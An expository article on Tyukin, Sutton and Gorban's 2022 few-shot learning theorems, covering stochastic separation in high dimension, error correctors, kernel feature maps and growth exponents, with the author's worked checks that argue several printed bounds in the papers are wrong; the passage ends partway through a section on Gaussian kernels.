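# Tyukin, Sutton and Gorban on learning from few examples with nonlinear feature maps

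## The few-shot problem and the 2021 theorem for unchanged features

Few-shot learning is the task of learning to recognise a new class from a handful of labelled examples. Software that already tells cats from dogs might have to learn to recognise foxes from five photographs. Modern systems often manage this, but learning theory has had trouble explaining why. In *Learning from few examples with nonlinear feature maps*, Tyukin, Sutton and Gorban (2022) gave conditions under which a very simple method succeeds with high probability, and asked what changes when the data first pass through a nonlinear transformation. Ivan Tyukin worked in the mathematics department of King's College London, and Oliver Sutton and Alexander Gorban at the University of Leicester. The paper appeared as a preprint in March 2022 and seems to have remained one. *Alexander N. Gorban*, a page in the online computer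 science bibliography dblp, lists no journal or conference version, though the three published a short related paper in conference proceedings in 2023.

Their method adds one linear rule to an already trained classifier. The classifier turns each input into a list of numbers, called features, and the new rule works on those features, which stay fixed. These theorems do not cover few-shot prompting, where a user puts worked examples into a chatbot's prompt, despite the shared name.

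### Why a handful of examples should not be enough

The classical theory of Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis measures how flexible a family of classifiers is. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d of a family is the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can split three points in every way but never four, so their VC dimension is 3; for flat boundaries in n dimensions it is n + 1. The longer paper of November 2022, Sutton, Gorban and Tyukin (2022), in *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Learning from Few Examples*, quotes a lower bound from this theory. To come within ε of the best error rate in the family, reliably and whatever the data distribution, a learner needs at least

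d / (320ε²)

examples, for small ε. With ε = 0.01 that is about 31 examples for every unit of VC dimension. Flat boundaries in 100 dimensions would need more than 3,000. The VC dimension of a neural network grows with its number of weights, and a family with d equal to one million would need over 31 million.

Five photographs of foxes are far fewer examples than this bound requires, but the bound concerns the worst case. For every learning method, there is some distribution on which it needs that many examples. The standard proof uses deliberately hard distributions. They put their weight on d points that the family can label in any way, and slightly biased coin flips determine the labels, so examples at one point carry no information about the labels at another. Photographs of foxes are not distributed like this, and the bound doesn't determine how many examples a learner needs on a particular,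 better-behaved distribution.

Experiments also give a reason to look at the data. Chiyuan Zhang and co-workers showed in 2016 that the same network, trained the same way, can generalise well from real labels and can also memorise random ones. The network's flexibility is the same in both cases, so it cannot explain why the network generalises only with real labels. Tyukin and colleagues therefore asked which properties of a data distribution would make it possible to learn from few examples.

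### The task and the rule

Suppose a classifier F assigns labels to points in n-dimensional space. The learner receives k examples of a new class, with k much smaller than n, and has no access to the old data on which F was trained. From the examples it must build a new classifier, F_new, that meets two demands:

- for x from the new class, F_new(x) is a new label with probability at least p_n;
- for x from the old data, F_new(x) = F(x) with probability at least p_e.

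"Few" is relative to the dimension of the data, so fifty examples count as few if the data have thousands of dimensions. The quantity p_e measures agreement with F, whether or not F is correct, so the old classifier's mistakes are kept along with its correct answers.

The rule that solves the task takes one line. Average the k examples to get a point x̄, draw the arrow from the origin to x̄, and place a plane at right angles to that arrow at a distance θ from the origin. Whatever lies on the plane or beyond it gets the new label:

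F_new(x) = new label if (x̄/‖x̄‖, x) ≥ θ, and F(x) otherwise.

The learner chooses a threshold and does no iterative training. The origin has to be at the centre of the old data, c_old, so the learner needs that much general knowledge of the old data.

Practitioners had already arrived at nearly the same rule. In the prototypical networks of Jake Snell, Kevin Swersky and Richard Zemel (2017), each class's prototype is the average of its examples in feature space, and a new input goes to the class with the nearest prototype. If the old data count as one class with its prototype at the origin, "nearer to x̄ than to the origin" means (x̄/‖x̄‖, x) > ‖x̄‖/2, which is the rule above with θ at half the length of the average. Snell and his co-authors train the features so that nearest-prototype classification works, whereas the theorems start from given features and establish when the plane is good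 enough.

### Separation in high dimension

The explanation that Gorban, Tyukin and several co-authors developed is based on the geometry of high-dimensional space. In three dimensions, the angle between two random directions differs from a right angle by more than 30 degrees half the time. The typical difference is about six degrees in 100 dimensions and about half a degree in 10,000. This tendency is called quasi-orthogonality.

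A related fact is that a point drawn uniformly from an n-dimensional ball of radius 1 is unlikely to lie far along a direction fixed in advance when n is large. The chance that it lies further than θ from the centre along that direction is at most ½(1−θ²)^(n/2), because the plane at distance θ cuts off a cap that fits inside half of a ball of radius (1−θ²)^(1/2). For θ = 0.5, the bound is 12% in 10 dimensions and about 3 in 10 million in 100 dimensions.

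Suppose the direction points at one member of a large random set. Nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface, so that member is almost certainly beyond the plane, while each of the others has only a tiny chance of being there too. Gorban and Tyukin (2017) added up these chances in *Stochastic Separation Theorems*. For 2.7 million random points in 100 dimensions, there is a probability of over 99% that every point has a plane separating it from all the others.

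Real data do not fill a ball evenly. In *General stochastic separation theorems with optimal bounds*, Grechuk, Gorban and Tyukin (2020) present a version that allows the density of the random point to exceed the uniform density by a factor that grows exponentially with n. The other points may be anywhere in the ball. The numbers below are for one choice of constants and a 99% chance of separation.

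| Dimension n | Allowed excess over uniform density | Largest set from which the point separates |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17.7 times | 0.06 points |
| 50 | 1.7 million times | 91 points |
| 100 | 3.1 × 10¹² times | 828,180 points |
| 200 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ times | 6.8 × 10¹³ points |

In 10 dimensions the guarantee does not cover even one point. It also depends on the dimension of the data itself, which can be lower than the number of columns in the file. As Grechuk and colleagues remark, points along a straight line are one-dimensional however many attributes describe them.

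Gorban and Tyukin wanted these theorems for correcting errors in AI systems. *High-dimensional separability for one- and few-shot learning* (Gorban, Grechuk and colleagues, 2021) lists the drawbacks of retraining a system after a mistake: it requires the full set of training data and heavy computing for each error, it may introduce new errors, and there is no guarantee that old skills survive. The paper proposes adding an external device, called a corrector, instead. The engineer records the situation in which the error occurred as one long vector, made up of the system's inputs, internal signals and outputs. A plane separates this vector from those of situations that the system handled well, and any later situation that falls on the error's side of the plane gets a corrected answer. The separation theorems show that such a plane very likely exists, and an explicit formula gives it. The corrector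 leaves the original system intact, so the engineer can remove it later. UKRI's *Turing AI Fellowship*, the public record of a grant that supported this research, lists software for building correctors among the outputs.

### The theorem of 2021

A corrector for one error has to detect one known point, but a new class contains many points, most of which the learner never sees. Tyukin, Gorban and colleagues (2021), in *Demystification of Few-shot and One-shot Learning*, treated memorising and generalising as separate tasks. In the memorising task, F_new must give the new label to all k given examples while keeping the old answers with probability p_e. In the generalising task, it may miss some of the given examples, but it must recognise unseen members of the class with probability p_n.

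Both results rely on a bound on density. The features of the old data lie in the unit ball, and their density is nowhere more than C·rⁿ times the uniform density, for some constants C and r. The guarantee for the old answers then follows in two steps. An old point changes its label only if it falls into the cap beyond the plane. The cap's share of the ball is at most ½(1−θ²)^(n/2), as before, and multiplying by the density ceiling gives

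p_e = 1 − (C/2)[r(1−θ²)^(1/2)]ⁿ.

The guarantee improves with dimension only if the quantity in square brackets is below 1, which depends on how tightly the old data bunch together. Take C = 1, θ = 0.5 and n = 100. If the old data are uniform (r = 1), the rule disturbs fewer than one old answer in three million. With r = 1.1, the guarantee is still p_e ≥ 0.996. With r = 1.2, the bracket exceeds 1 and the formula gives a negative number, which becomes more negative as dimensions are added.

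For memorising, θ is the smallest projection of any given example onto the direction of the average, so that every example lies on or beyond the plane. This can work even when the examples have nothing in common. Ten vectors of length 1, all at right angles to one another, each have a projection of 1/√10, or about 0.32, onto the direction of their average. In 100 dimensions with uniform old data, that gives p_e of about 0.997, so the rule memorises ten unrelated examples while leaving almost all the old answers unchanged. However, an eleventh vector at right angles to the first ten has a projection of zero, so the rule misses it.

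Generalising therefore also needs an assumption about the new class. Its features must lie in a ball around a centre, c_new, again with bounded density, and the average of the examples must be further from the origin than its likely error as an estimate of c_new. Quasi-orthogonality keeps that error small because the examples deviate from c_new in nearly perpendicular directions, so their deviations don't add up in the same direction. With suitable constants, p_n and p_e both approach 1 exponentially fast as n grows. The 2022 paper gives a more general form of the formula for p_n.

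The theorem's conclusion is strong, but nobody can check the density of a new class from five examples, so in practice the assumption about density has to rest on experience with similar classes. More seriously, Gorban and colleagues from the same research group argued, also in 2021, that real data often form many small dense clusters, for which bounds on density fail. They proved separate theorems for that case. Tyukin and colleagues suggest using the 2021 conditions as a target for training, since a network whose features meet them will be able to learn new classes from few examples.

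### Feature maps and kernels

Because the formula for p_e has the dimension n as an exponent, the guarantee is weak or empty if the features have only ten dimensions. Transforming the features might supply the missing dimensions.

A feature map φ is a function that sends each data point to a point in another space, the feature space, which is often much larger and may have infinitely many dimensions. In two dimensions, for example, the map

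φ(x) = (1, √2x₁, √2x₂, x₁², x₂², √2x₁x₂)

turns two coordinates into six. The inner product of two mapped points comes out as ((x, y) + 1)², which anyone can compute from the original coordinates without writing down φ at all. A function with this property, κ(x, y) = (φ(x), φ(y)), is a kernel. Tyukin and colleagues name three families in the 2022 paper:

- polynomial kernels, κ(x, y) = ((x, y) + 1)^m, with degree m;
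- Gaussian kernels, κ(x, y) = exp(−‖x−y‖²/(2σ²)), with width σ;
- Laplacian kernels, κ(x, y) = exp(−λ‖x−y‖), with rate λ.

The layers of a neural network that turn an input into features are also a feature map. The identity map, which leaves every point unchanged, is another, and it is the case covered by the 2021 theorem.

Kernels suit the averaging rule because it uses only inner products. The projection of a mapped point φ(x) onto the average of the mapped examples equals (1/k)Σκ(xᵢ, x) divided by the length of that average, which can also be computed from kernel values. Classifying a new point takes k evaluations of κ, however large the feature space is. A quadratic map turns 784-pixel images of handwritten digits into 308,505 features, according to lecture slides from Columbia University, and a Gaussian kernel corresponds to infinitely many features.

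If the number of features could replace n in the formula, the guarantees that the table gives only for data of very high dimension would also hold for data of modest dimension. Tyukin and colleagues found some encouragement for this in a numerical experiment. They drew points uniformly from a cube and tried to separate one from 20,000 others with a plane in feature space, and the choice of kernel markedly affected how often this worked.

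However, we cannot just substitute the larger dimension into the 2021 theorem. Two coordinates still describe every point after the quadratic map above, so the mapped data lie on a curved two-dimensional sheet in a six-dimensional space. Because the sheet has zero six-dimensional volume, the data have no bounded density in that space. The assumption behind the formula for p_e therefore fails, and a theorem for nonlinear feature maps has to measure volume in some other way.

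## How a nonlinear feature map enters the 2022 guarantee

Tyukin and colleagues measure volume in the original data space, where the data can have a density, and use the feature map only to decide which points to count. For a centre c in feature space and a radius r, they define

V_φ(c, r) = the n-dimensional volume of the set of data points x with ‖φ(x) − c‖ ≤ r.

The definition uses a ball in feature space but measures volume in data space, so it makes sense even when the feature space has infinitely many dimensions and no ordinary notion of volume.

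### The growth exponent

The 2021 theorem relied on one fact about volume: in n dimensions, the volume of a ball shrinks as the nth power of its radius, so a slightly smaller ball holds a tiny share of the larger one. The 2022 paper turns this fact into an assumption about φ. For any two centres c₁ and c₂ and any radii r₁ ≤ r₂, it requires

V_φ(c₁, r₁) / V_φ(c₂, r₂) ≤ C(r₁/r₂)^α

whenever the volume in the denominator is not zero. The constant C and the growth exponent α may depend on the two centres, and the volumes must be finite. (This C belongs to the feature map and has nothing to do with the C in the 2021 density bound.)

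For the identity map, V_φ(c, r) is the volume of an ordinary ball, wherever its centre is. The ratio of the volumes at radii r₁ and r₂ is exactly (r₁/r₂)^n, so C = 1 and α = n. With 50-dimensional data, halving the radius reduces the volume to about 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ of its original value. If α were only 25, the condition would guarantee only that the volume falls to at most about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of its original value.

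In the proof, the larger ball contains a whole class, and the smaller ball has a nearby centre that depends on the examples. The theorem therefore uses the worst case, defining β(c, s) as the smallest α over all small balls whose centres lie within distance s of c, and taking the largest C over the same centres. The paper sometimes writes the two centres in the opposite order, but the proof requires the order used here.

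The identity map is the only one for which the paper gives an exponent. The quadratic kernel, κ(x, y) = ((x, y) + 1)², shows how a nonlinear map can change it. The squared distance between φ(x) and φ(0) is

κ(x, x) − 2κ(x, 0) + κ(0, 0) = (‖x‖² + 1)² − 1,

so a ball of radius r around φ(0) receives the points with ‖x‖² ≤ (1 + r²)^(1/2) − 1. For small r their volume varies like r^n, as it does for the identity map, but for large r it grows only like r^(n/2). The best exponent that works at every radius is n/2. For balls of radius up to 1 it is about 0.85n, which is still less than n, although the quadratic map produces many more features than there were coordinates.

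Smoothness also limits how far a feature map, such as that of a polynomial or Gaussian kernel, can raise the exponent. At very small scales smooth maps are nearly linear, so the volume of data mapped into a tiny ball of radius r around a mapped point shrinks like r^n, however many features there are. Because β is the smallest exponent over nearby centres, it can exceed n only if no mapped point lies within distance s of c. This may well happen in high-dimensional feature spaces, where the points of a class can all lie at nearly the same distance from their average. The Laplacian kernel is not smooth, and its exponent around a mapped point is 2n.

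### The two density assumptions

The features of the old data must all lie within some distance r_old of c_old. Within the region of data space that φ maps into this ball, the density of the old data must nowhere exceed

A_old / V_φ(c_old, r_old).

The same must hold for the new class, with c_new, r_new and A_new. A uniform distribution over the region has A = 1, while A = 10 allows the density to reach ten times the uniform density in places. The 2021 theorem allowed an excess of C·rⁿ, and the new assumptions cover that case by letting A grow with n.

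Both assumptions prevent a region of tiny volume from holding a large share of the data. *Correction of AI systems by linear discriminants* (2018), from the same research programme, used a looser condition of this kind called "smeared absolute continuity", which relates the probability of sets to their volume as that volume approaches zero.

Measuring volume in data space solves the curved-sheet problem only if the data have a density there. Photographs described by thousands of pixel values probably lie close to a surface of much lower dimension. If they lay exactly on it, no upper bound on the density would hold, even for the identity map. The theorem would then have to use coordinates along the surface and replace n with the surface's dimension.

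### From the examples to the plane

The argument is simplest if the features are scaled so that r_new = 1. Let uᵢ = φ(xᵢ) − c_new be the vector from the centre of the new class to the ith mapped example. These vectors have length at most 1, and the proof first shows that they are probably close to perpendicular to one another.

Take a number δ between 0 and 1. If u₂ has a component larger than δ along the direction of u₁, then φ(x₂) lies in a cap of the ball around c_new. Every point in the cap is within (1−δ²)^(1/2) of the centre of the cap's flat base. To check this, let t ≥ δ be the component of such a point along u₁. The rest of its squared length is at most 1 − t², so its squared distance from the centre of the base is at most

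(t − δ)² + 1 − t² = 1 + δ² − 2tδ ≤ 1 − δ².

The cap fits inside a smaller ball. This follows from Pythagoras' theorem alone, so it also holds in infinitely many dimensions. The growth condition limits how much data φ can map into that ball. Together with the upper bound on the density, this means φ(x₂) lands in the cap with probability at most C·A_new(1−δ²)^(β/2), where β = β(c_new, δ).

There is a second cap on the opposite side, and there are k(k−1)/2 pairs of examples. Adding up the chances, all pairs satisfy |(uᵢ, uⱼ)| ≤ δ with probability at least

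1 − C·A_new·k(k−1)(1−δ²)^(β/2).

With C = A_new = 1 and δ = 0.5, this bound is positive for up to 36 examples when β = 50, and for almost 1.8 million when β = 200. Grechuk and colleagues describe the same relation for random points on a sphere, with the dimension in place of the 2022 lemma's β. If there are N points, they are all nearly perpendicular to each other once the dimension exceeds some multiple of the logarithm of N.

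The next step concerns the average of the mapped examples, φ̄. Its squared distance from c_new is

(1/k²)[Σ‖uᵢ‖² + Σ(uᵢ, uⱼ)],

where the second sum runs over all pairs with i ≠ j. The squared lengths contribute at most 1/k. If the arrows are nearly perpendicular, the other terms contribute at most (k−1)δ/k. The distance from φ̄ to c_new is then no more than

U = (1/k + (k−1)δ/k)^(1/2).

Tyukin and colleagues call this result "the law of high dimension". It also includes a lower bound, which the few-shot theorem does not need. Most of the examples lie close to the surface of their ball, so for small δ the average of k of them is at least roughly 1/√k from the centre.

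With c_old at the origin, let D be the length of φ̄. The learner can compute it from the examples:

D = (1/k)(Σᵢ Σⱼ κ(xᵢ, xⱼ))^(1/2).

Since c_new is within U of φ̄, its projection onto the direction of φ̄ is at least Δ = D − U. If Δ is positive, the learner can place the plane at a distance θ between 0 and Δ from the origin, and c_new then lies beyond it by at least Δ − θ. (The theorem also requires that Δ − θ be no more than r_new.) The rule needs only kernel values:

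F_new(x) = new label if (1/k)Σκ(xᵢ, x) ≥ θD, and F(x) otherwise.

The double sum for D takes k² kernel evaluations, and the learner has to do it only once.

### The guarantees

The rule misses a new-class point only if the point falls on the origin's side of the plane, in a cap that starts at least Δ − θ from c_new. Enclosing this cap in a smaller ball, as before, and multiplying by the probability that the average is accurate gives

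p_n = [1 − C·A_new·k(k−1)(1−δ²)^(β(c_new, δ)/2)] × [1 − C·A_new(1−(Δ−θ)²)^(β(c_new, Δ−θ)/2)].

An old point changes its label only if its features lie beyond the plane, in a cap at distance θ from the origin, so

p_e = 1 − C·A_old(1−θ²/r_old²)^(β(0, θ)/2).

For the identity map and uniform old data, this is the 2021 formula without its factor of ½. That factor came from fitting the cap into half a ball, and the growth condition does not determine what share of the data φ sends into half a ball. Moving the plane outwards, towards c_new, preserves more of the old answers but makes the rule more likely to miss members of the new class.

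The learner can apply the rule without knowing C, A or β, but it cannot compute the guarantees without them.

This worked example uses the identity map, unit balls for both classes, and C = A_old = A_new = 1. There are five examples whose average has length D = 1.5, with δ = 0.5 and θ = 0.4. Then U = (0.2 + 0.4)^(1/2) ≈ 0.775, so Δ ≈ 0.725 and Δ − θ ≈ 0.325. Only the exponent is left to choose, and for this map it equals n.

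| Exponent | p_n at least | p_e at least |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | no guarantee | 0.58 |
| 25 | 0.34 | 0.89 |
| 50 | 0.92 | 0.987 |
| 200 | 0.99998 | 0.99999997 |

At n = 10, the bound on the probability that the examples are nearly perpendicular is negative, so the formula for p_n gives no useful guarantee. This remains true up to n = 20. A nonlinear feature map can weaken the guarantee considerably if it lowers the exponent. If the map halves the exponent for 50-dimensional data and leaves everything else unchanged, the row for n = 25 applies, and the guarantee for the new class falls from 0.92 to 0.34.

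An average of length 1.5 suggests that c_new is about 1.43 from the origin, so the two classes' unit balls overlap. The guarantees still hold because in 50 dimensions hardly any of either ball's volume lies on the wrong side of the plane. The bounds are also conservative. At n = 50, the rule would relabel only about 0.15% of uniformly distributed old data, while the formula allows 1.3%.

The formula for p_n does not reflect the benefit of extra examples. For the same class at n = 50, with samples of typical length and the best choice of δ, it gives about 0.95 for one example, 0.92 for five and 0.86 for twenty. With more examples, their deviations from c_new cancel, the average gets shorter, and D falls slightly faster than U. Yet the plane's direction improves, as the projection of c_new onto that direction rises from about 1.18 with one example to 1.37 with five and 1.42 with twenty. The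 theorem can establish that a few examples are enough, but it is not suitable for deciding how many to collect.

### What the kernel experiment adds

Tyukin and colleagues also took pairs of points from the same kind of cube and estimated how often the two points are close enough to perpendicular in feature space to count as separated. The choice of kernel has a large effect here, as it did when they separated one point from 20,000 others.

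Both results motivate the theorem but do not test it, because the experiments do not introduce a new class, average any examples or measure α or β. A kernel could make random points easy to separate and still have a small exponent around the centres that matter for p_n and p_e. The paper leaves the detailed study of particular maps to later work.

### Checks on the printed theorem

The formulas above treat the radius of the new class differently from the printed ones. The dblp record for the paper by Tyukin and colleagues lists no corrected version, but readers can do the following checks by hand.

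The printed p_n contains two errors. Its term for missed points uses (r_new² − (Δ−θ)²)^(1/2), but the growth condition gives this quantity divided by r_new. Its term for the average has an extra factor of r_new that does not appear in the corresponding line of the proof. Neither error matters when r_new = 1, but for r_new = 0.5 and an exponent of 50, the printed chance of missing a new point is too small by a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵.

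The lemma on near-perpendicular examples has a related problem when the radius is greater than 1. As printed, it bounds the inner products by δ·r_new, although inner products scale with the square of the radius. For points drawn uniformly from a ball of radius 10 in 100 dimensions, with δ = 0.5, the lemma puts the inner product of two points between −5 and 5 with near certainty. But these inner products typically have a magnitude of about 10, and only about 38% of pairs fall within that range. Dividing all features by r_new at the start removes both problems.

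Δ depends on the length of the average, so the printed probability p_n changes from sample to sample. The learner can avoid this by fixing the margin Δ − θ in advance and setting θ after the examples arrive.

The theorem puts c_old at the origin, which causes a more serious problem for Gaussian and Laplacian kernels. For these kernels κ(x, x) = exp(0) = 1, so every mapped point is at distance exactly 1 from the origin. A ball centred at the origin contains no mapped points if its radius is below 1 and all of them otherwise. On the whole of n-dimensional space, V_φ(0, r) is therefore either zero or infinite.

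The density assumption for the old data then cannot hold. If r_old is below 1, no data maps into the ball. If r_old is 1 or more, the upper bound on the density is A_old divided by an infinite volume, which is zero, and a probability density cannot be zero everywhere. The theorem remains true for these kernels, but no distribution meets its conditions, so it gives no guarantee for two of the three families of nonlinear kernels that the paper names. Polynomial kernels avoid this problem because their mapped points have length (‖x‖² + 1)^(m/2), which grows with ‖x‖, so the inputs mapped into any ball around the origin occupy a finite volume.

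One remedy is to centre the features, that is, to replace φ(x) by φ(x) − c_old. For a Gaussian or Laplacian kernel, the squared distance from φ(x) to c_old is

1 + ‖c_old‖² − 2(φ(x), c_old).

If c_old is an average of mapped points, the last term tends to zero as x moves far away. A ball around c_old with a radius below (1 + ‖c_old‖²)^(1/2) therefore excludes all distant points, so only a finite volume of the data space maps into it. The density assumption can then hold if the old data fit into such a ball and the growth condition covers only the radii needed in the proof.

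Sutton and colleagues include this freedom in their later rule, which assigns the new label when (φ(x) − φ̄, φ̄ − c_old) ≥ θ, where c_old can be any fixed point. When θ = 0, the plane passes through the average of the new examples, and a negative θ moves it towards the old data.

Centring requires some knowledge of the old data. When the feature space is infinite-dimensional, the learner cannot store c_old as a list of numbers, but it can estimate c_old from N reference points zⱼ. The estimate of (φ(x), c_old) is then (1/N)Σκ(zⱼ, x), which adds N kernel evaluations for every new input. In the original task, the learner has no access to the old data, so whoever trains the first classifier has to choose and keep these reference points.

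The alternative is to restrict the data to a bounded region, such as images whose pixel values all lie between 0 and 1, and to count volume only inside it. This region is a cube of volume 1, and V_φ(0, r) is 0 for r below 1 and 1 otherwise. Old data distributed uniformly over the cube satisfy the density assumption with r_old = 1 and A_old = 1, even without moving the origin. p_e depends on how much of the cube the kernel maps beyond the plane, and the March paper does not calculate this for any kernel.

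## What polynomial, Gaussian and neural network feature maps do

Sutton and colleagues published calculations for particular feature maps eight months later, in their longer paper of November 2022. They separated quasi-orthogonality from localisation (how closely the mapped points of a class gather around their centre), two effects that the growth exponent had combined. A feature map can improve one and damage the other, which a single exponent does not show.

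### Separate terms for the two effects

The November paper replaces the exponent with probabilities. For x and y drawn independently from the new class, it defines:

- λ_new(r), the probability that ‖φ(x) − c_new‖ ≤ r;
- p(δ), the probability that (φ(x) − c_new, φ(y) − c_new) ≤ δ;
- s_new(t), the probability that (φ(x) − c_new, c_old − c_new) ≤ t.

The first measures localisation, and the second measures quasi-orthogonality. The third measures how rarely members of the new class deviate towards the old data. λ_old and s_old are defined the same way for the old data, with the two centres swapped. Unlike the March lemma, p(δ) limits only positive inner products. Negative ones need no limit because deviations in opposite directions cancel and bring the average closer to the centre.

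The rule gives x the new label when (φ(x) − φ̄, φ̄ − c_old) ≥ θ. Let L be the distance between c_new and c_old, let w = φ̄ − c_new be the error of the average, and let u = φ(x) − c_new. The left side of the rule is then

(u, c_new − c_old) + (u, w) − (w, c_new − c_old) − ‖w‖².

If the average were exactly right, only the first term would remain. If ‖w‖ ≤ a and ‖u‖ ≤ b, the other three terms can lower the total by at most ab + aL + a². The new point x is independent of the examples, so the probability of a good average multiplies the rest:

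p_n = P(‖w‖ ≤ a) · [λ_new(b) + s_new(η) − 1], with η = −θ − a(a + b + L).

The same reasoning for the old data, with a no larger than L, gives

p_e = P(‖w‖ ≤ a) · [λ_old(b) + s_old(ξ) − 1], with ξ = θ + (L − a)² − ab.

A bracketed expression counts as zero when it is negative. The paper's formulas for η and ξ contain two more parameters, γ and ε. The versions here use the best values of both and correct a slip in the formula for ξ, explained below.

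Both guarantees are strong when η and ξ are well above zero. Changing θ only moves margin from one class to the other, because the sum η + ξ = L² − 3aL − 2ab does not depend on θ. With b = 1 for both classes and an average within 0.5 of c_new, the sum is positive only when the centres are more than 2 apart. If the average is within 0.25, a distance of about 1.2 is enough. So how close together the classes can be depends largely on how accurately a few examples locate c_new.

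### How orthogonality makes up for poor localisation

The remaining factor, P(‖w‖ ≤ a), has its own theorem. For any δ, it is at least

1 − k[1 − λ_new(r)] − k(k−1)[1 − p(δ)], where r = (ka² − (k−1)δ)^(1/2).

The proof expands the squared length of the average, as in March. If all k examples lie within r of c_new and no pair has an inner product above δ, then ‖w‖ ≤ a, where r depends on δ. With ten examples and a target of a = 0.5, if inner products can be as high as 0.25, every example must lie within 0.5 of the centre, so averaging gains nothing. If the inner products stay below 0.05, the examples may lie up to 1.43 away. The average of a widely scattered class can therefore be easy to estimate, provided its members deviate in nearly perpendicular directions.

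This theorem is correct but very conservative. Suppose the feature map is the identity and a class is spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1.43 around c_new. For ten examples, the theorem guarantees a 90% chance that their average lies within 0.5 of c_new only once the dimension reaches about 16,000. In 100 dimensions, the average already comes that close more than 90% of the time. The theorem requires every pair's inner product to stay within the limit, whereas in a real sample positive and negative inner products largely cancel.

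### The upper bounds are wrong

Sutton and colleagues also state that the same terms limit the success of the rule from above, and they cite this as evidence that orthogonality and localisation are of fundamental importance. For the new class, their upper bound is

1 − P(‖w‖ > a) · [1 − λ_new(b) − s_new(η)].

The rule is guaranteed to recognise a point if the average is good, the point is near the centre and the projection is favourable. The proof then assumes that the rule fails when all three conditions fail, which does not follow.

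A small example shows this. Put all the new data at (1, 0), take c_new = (0, 0), c_old = (0, 1) and θ = 0, and set a = b = 0.5 and γ = ε = 1. The printed formula is

η = −θ − L²/(2γ) − (ε + γ + 2)a²/2 − b²/(2ε),

which here gives −1.125. The average is at distance 1 from c_new, no data lie within 0.5 of it, and the projection towards c_old is 0, so all three conditions fail and the upper bound is zero. Yet every new point coincides with the average, and the rule recognises all of them. The matching bound for the old data fails too. With old data at (−1, 1), it puts the chance of keeping the old answer at zero, although the rule keeps every one.

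The theorem allows any centre, including a c_new placed away from the data, but the problem is far more general than that case. The theorem takes the best value over all positive a, b, γ and ε. As a, b and γ shrink towards zero, all three conditions become almost certain to fail, whatever the data, as long as neither the points nor their average fall exactly on the centre. The upper bound is therefore zero for practically every class with a density, including classes for which the lower bound is close to 1.

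The lower bound on recognising the new class holds. The lower bound on keeping old answers needs a correction, because the printed ξ contains the term (ε + γ − 2)a²/2 where the paper's proof gives (ε/2 + γ − 1)a². This makes ξ too large by γa²/2. For example, on a line, let c_old = 0 and c_new = 1, with all the examples at 0.5 and all the old data at −0.5. For θ = −0.6, a = b = 0.5, γ = 3 and ε = 1, the printed theorem guarantees that the rule keeps every old answer. But each old point scores (−0.5 − 0.5) × 0.5 = −0.5, which is above θ, so the rule relabels them all.

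The theorems show that orthogonality and localisation together are sufficient for learning from a few examples, but not whether either is necessary. The upper bound on P(‖w‖ ≤ a) is valid but rarely useful, because with ten examples it drops below 1 only if fewer than one pair in 90 has an inner product of δ or less.

Sutton, Gorban and Tyukin returned to the subject in a conference paper, *A Geometric View on the Role of Nonlinear Feature Maps in Few-Shot Learning* (2023). The example above contradicts the upper bounds themselves as well as their proof, so no later version can prove them as stated. *Relative intrinsic dimensionality is intrinsic to learning* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) gives valid upper bounds for a closely related rule, based on how often pairs of points can be separated.

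### Polynomial kernels

To apply the lower bounds to a kernel, one needs values for λ, p and s. The November paper gets them from volumes in data space. If a class is uniform over the region that φ maps into a ball of radius r around c_new, then λ_new(qr), for q between 0 and 1, is exactly the ball ratio

V_φ(c_new, qr) / V_φ(c_new, r).

A similar ratio for caps gives p and s. For a class whose density reaches A_new times the uniform density, the guarantee weakens to 1 − A_new(1 − ratio). With a ball ratio of 0.35, this bound is already below zero at A_new = 1.6, so it guarantees nothing.

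For a linear kernel, the ball ratio is qⁿ. For the quadratic kernel, Sutton and colleagues derive a bound that behaves like q^(n/2) when the ball in feature space is large. In 20 dimensions with q = 0.9, these formulas give 0.12 and 0.35, so the quadratic map appears to bring nearly three times as many points into the inner ball. The derivation takes c_new from data spread uniformly over a cube. (The simplified formula needs a cube that extends √3 from the origin along each axis, not 1/√3 as printed.) However, in 20 dimensions, the region that φ maps into the ball is about 250,000 times as large as the cube, so A_new is very large and the formula provides no guarantee about λ_new for the cube itself.

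Data distributed uniformly in the unit ball avoids this difficulty, and the ratio can be computed directly from the kernel ((x, y) + 1)^m. The table gives the share of the class that lies within 90% of its greatest distance from c_new.

| Degree m | n = 20 | n = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.015 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.040 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.081 |
| 4 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.19 |

The quadratic kernel gains less here than the formula q^(n/2) suggests, because within the unit ball its linear terms still matter.

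Under the March theorem, these gains look like losses, because a larger ball ratio means a lower growth exponent. In the November paper, a ratio near 1 is favourable. Both are reasonable because the two proofs use the ratio differently. The March proof uses the volume of a ball only as an upper bound on the volume of the cap inside it. If the ball holds much of the data, the bound is high and the guarantee is weak, even when the cap is nearly empty. The November proof measures the cap separately, so the ball ratio can describe localisation. The best case is a ball around c_new that contains almost the whole class, with almost nothing in the caps.

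Sutton and colleagues estimated both ratios by simulation for degrees 1 to 5 and dimensions 1, 5, 10, 20 and 40. They drew 1,000 points uniformly from the unit ball to locate the centre and 100,000 more to estimate the volumes. Raising the degree improved both localisation and orthogonality. Raising the dimension of the data improved orthogonality but worsened localisation, as the second column of the table shows.

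The improvement in localisation is relative to the distance from c_new to the furthest mapped point of the class. In 20 dimensions, that distance grows from 1 at degree 1 to about 5.5 at degree 5, and most of the class moves outwards too. The guarantees depend on how a and b compare with L, so the higher degree helps only if it also moves the two classes' centres apart. These simulations involve a single class, so they cannot show whether it does.

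### Gaussian kernels

The width σ of a Gaussian kernel decides how quickly two points become unrelated. In the simulations, narrowing the kernel made the mapped points more nearly orthogonal and also scattered them further from their average. (This part of the paper writes σ where the usual formula has σ², so its settings of 1 and ¼ are widths of 1 and ½.)

The loss is easy to calculate for points drawn uniformly from a unit ball in very high dimension, where two random points are almost always about √2 apart. With a width of 1, their kernel value is about 0.37, and c_new is 0.61 from the origin. The average of ten examples is typically about 0.25 from c_new. With a width of ½, the kernel value falls to 0.018 and c_new is only 0.14 from the origin. The typical error rises to 0.31, more than twice that distance. An unseen member of the class is then hardly more similar to the examples than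 an unrelated point is.

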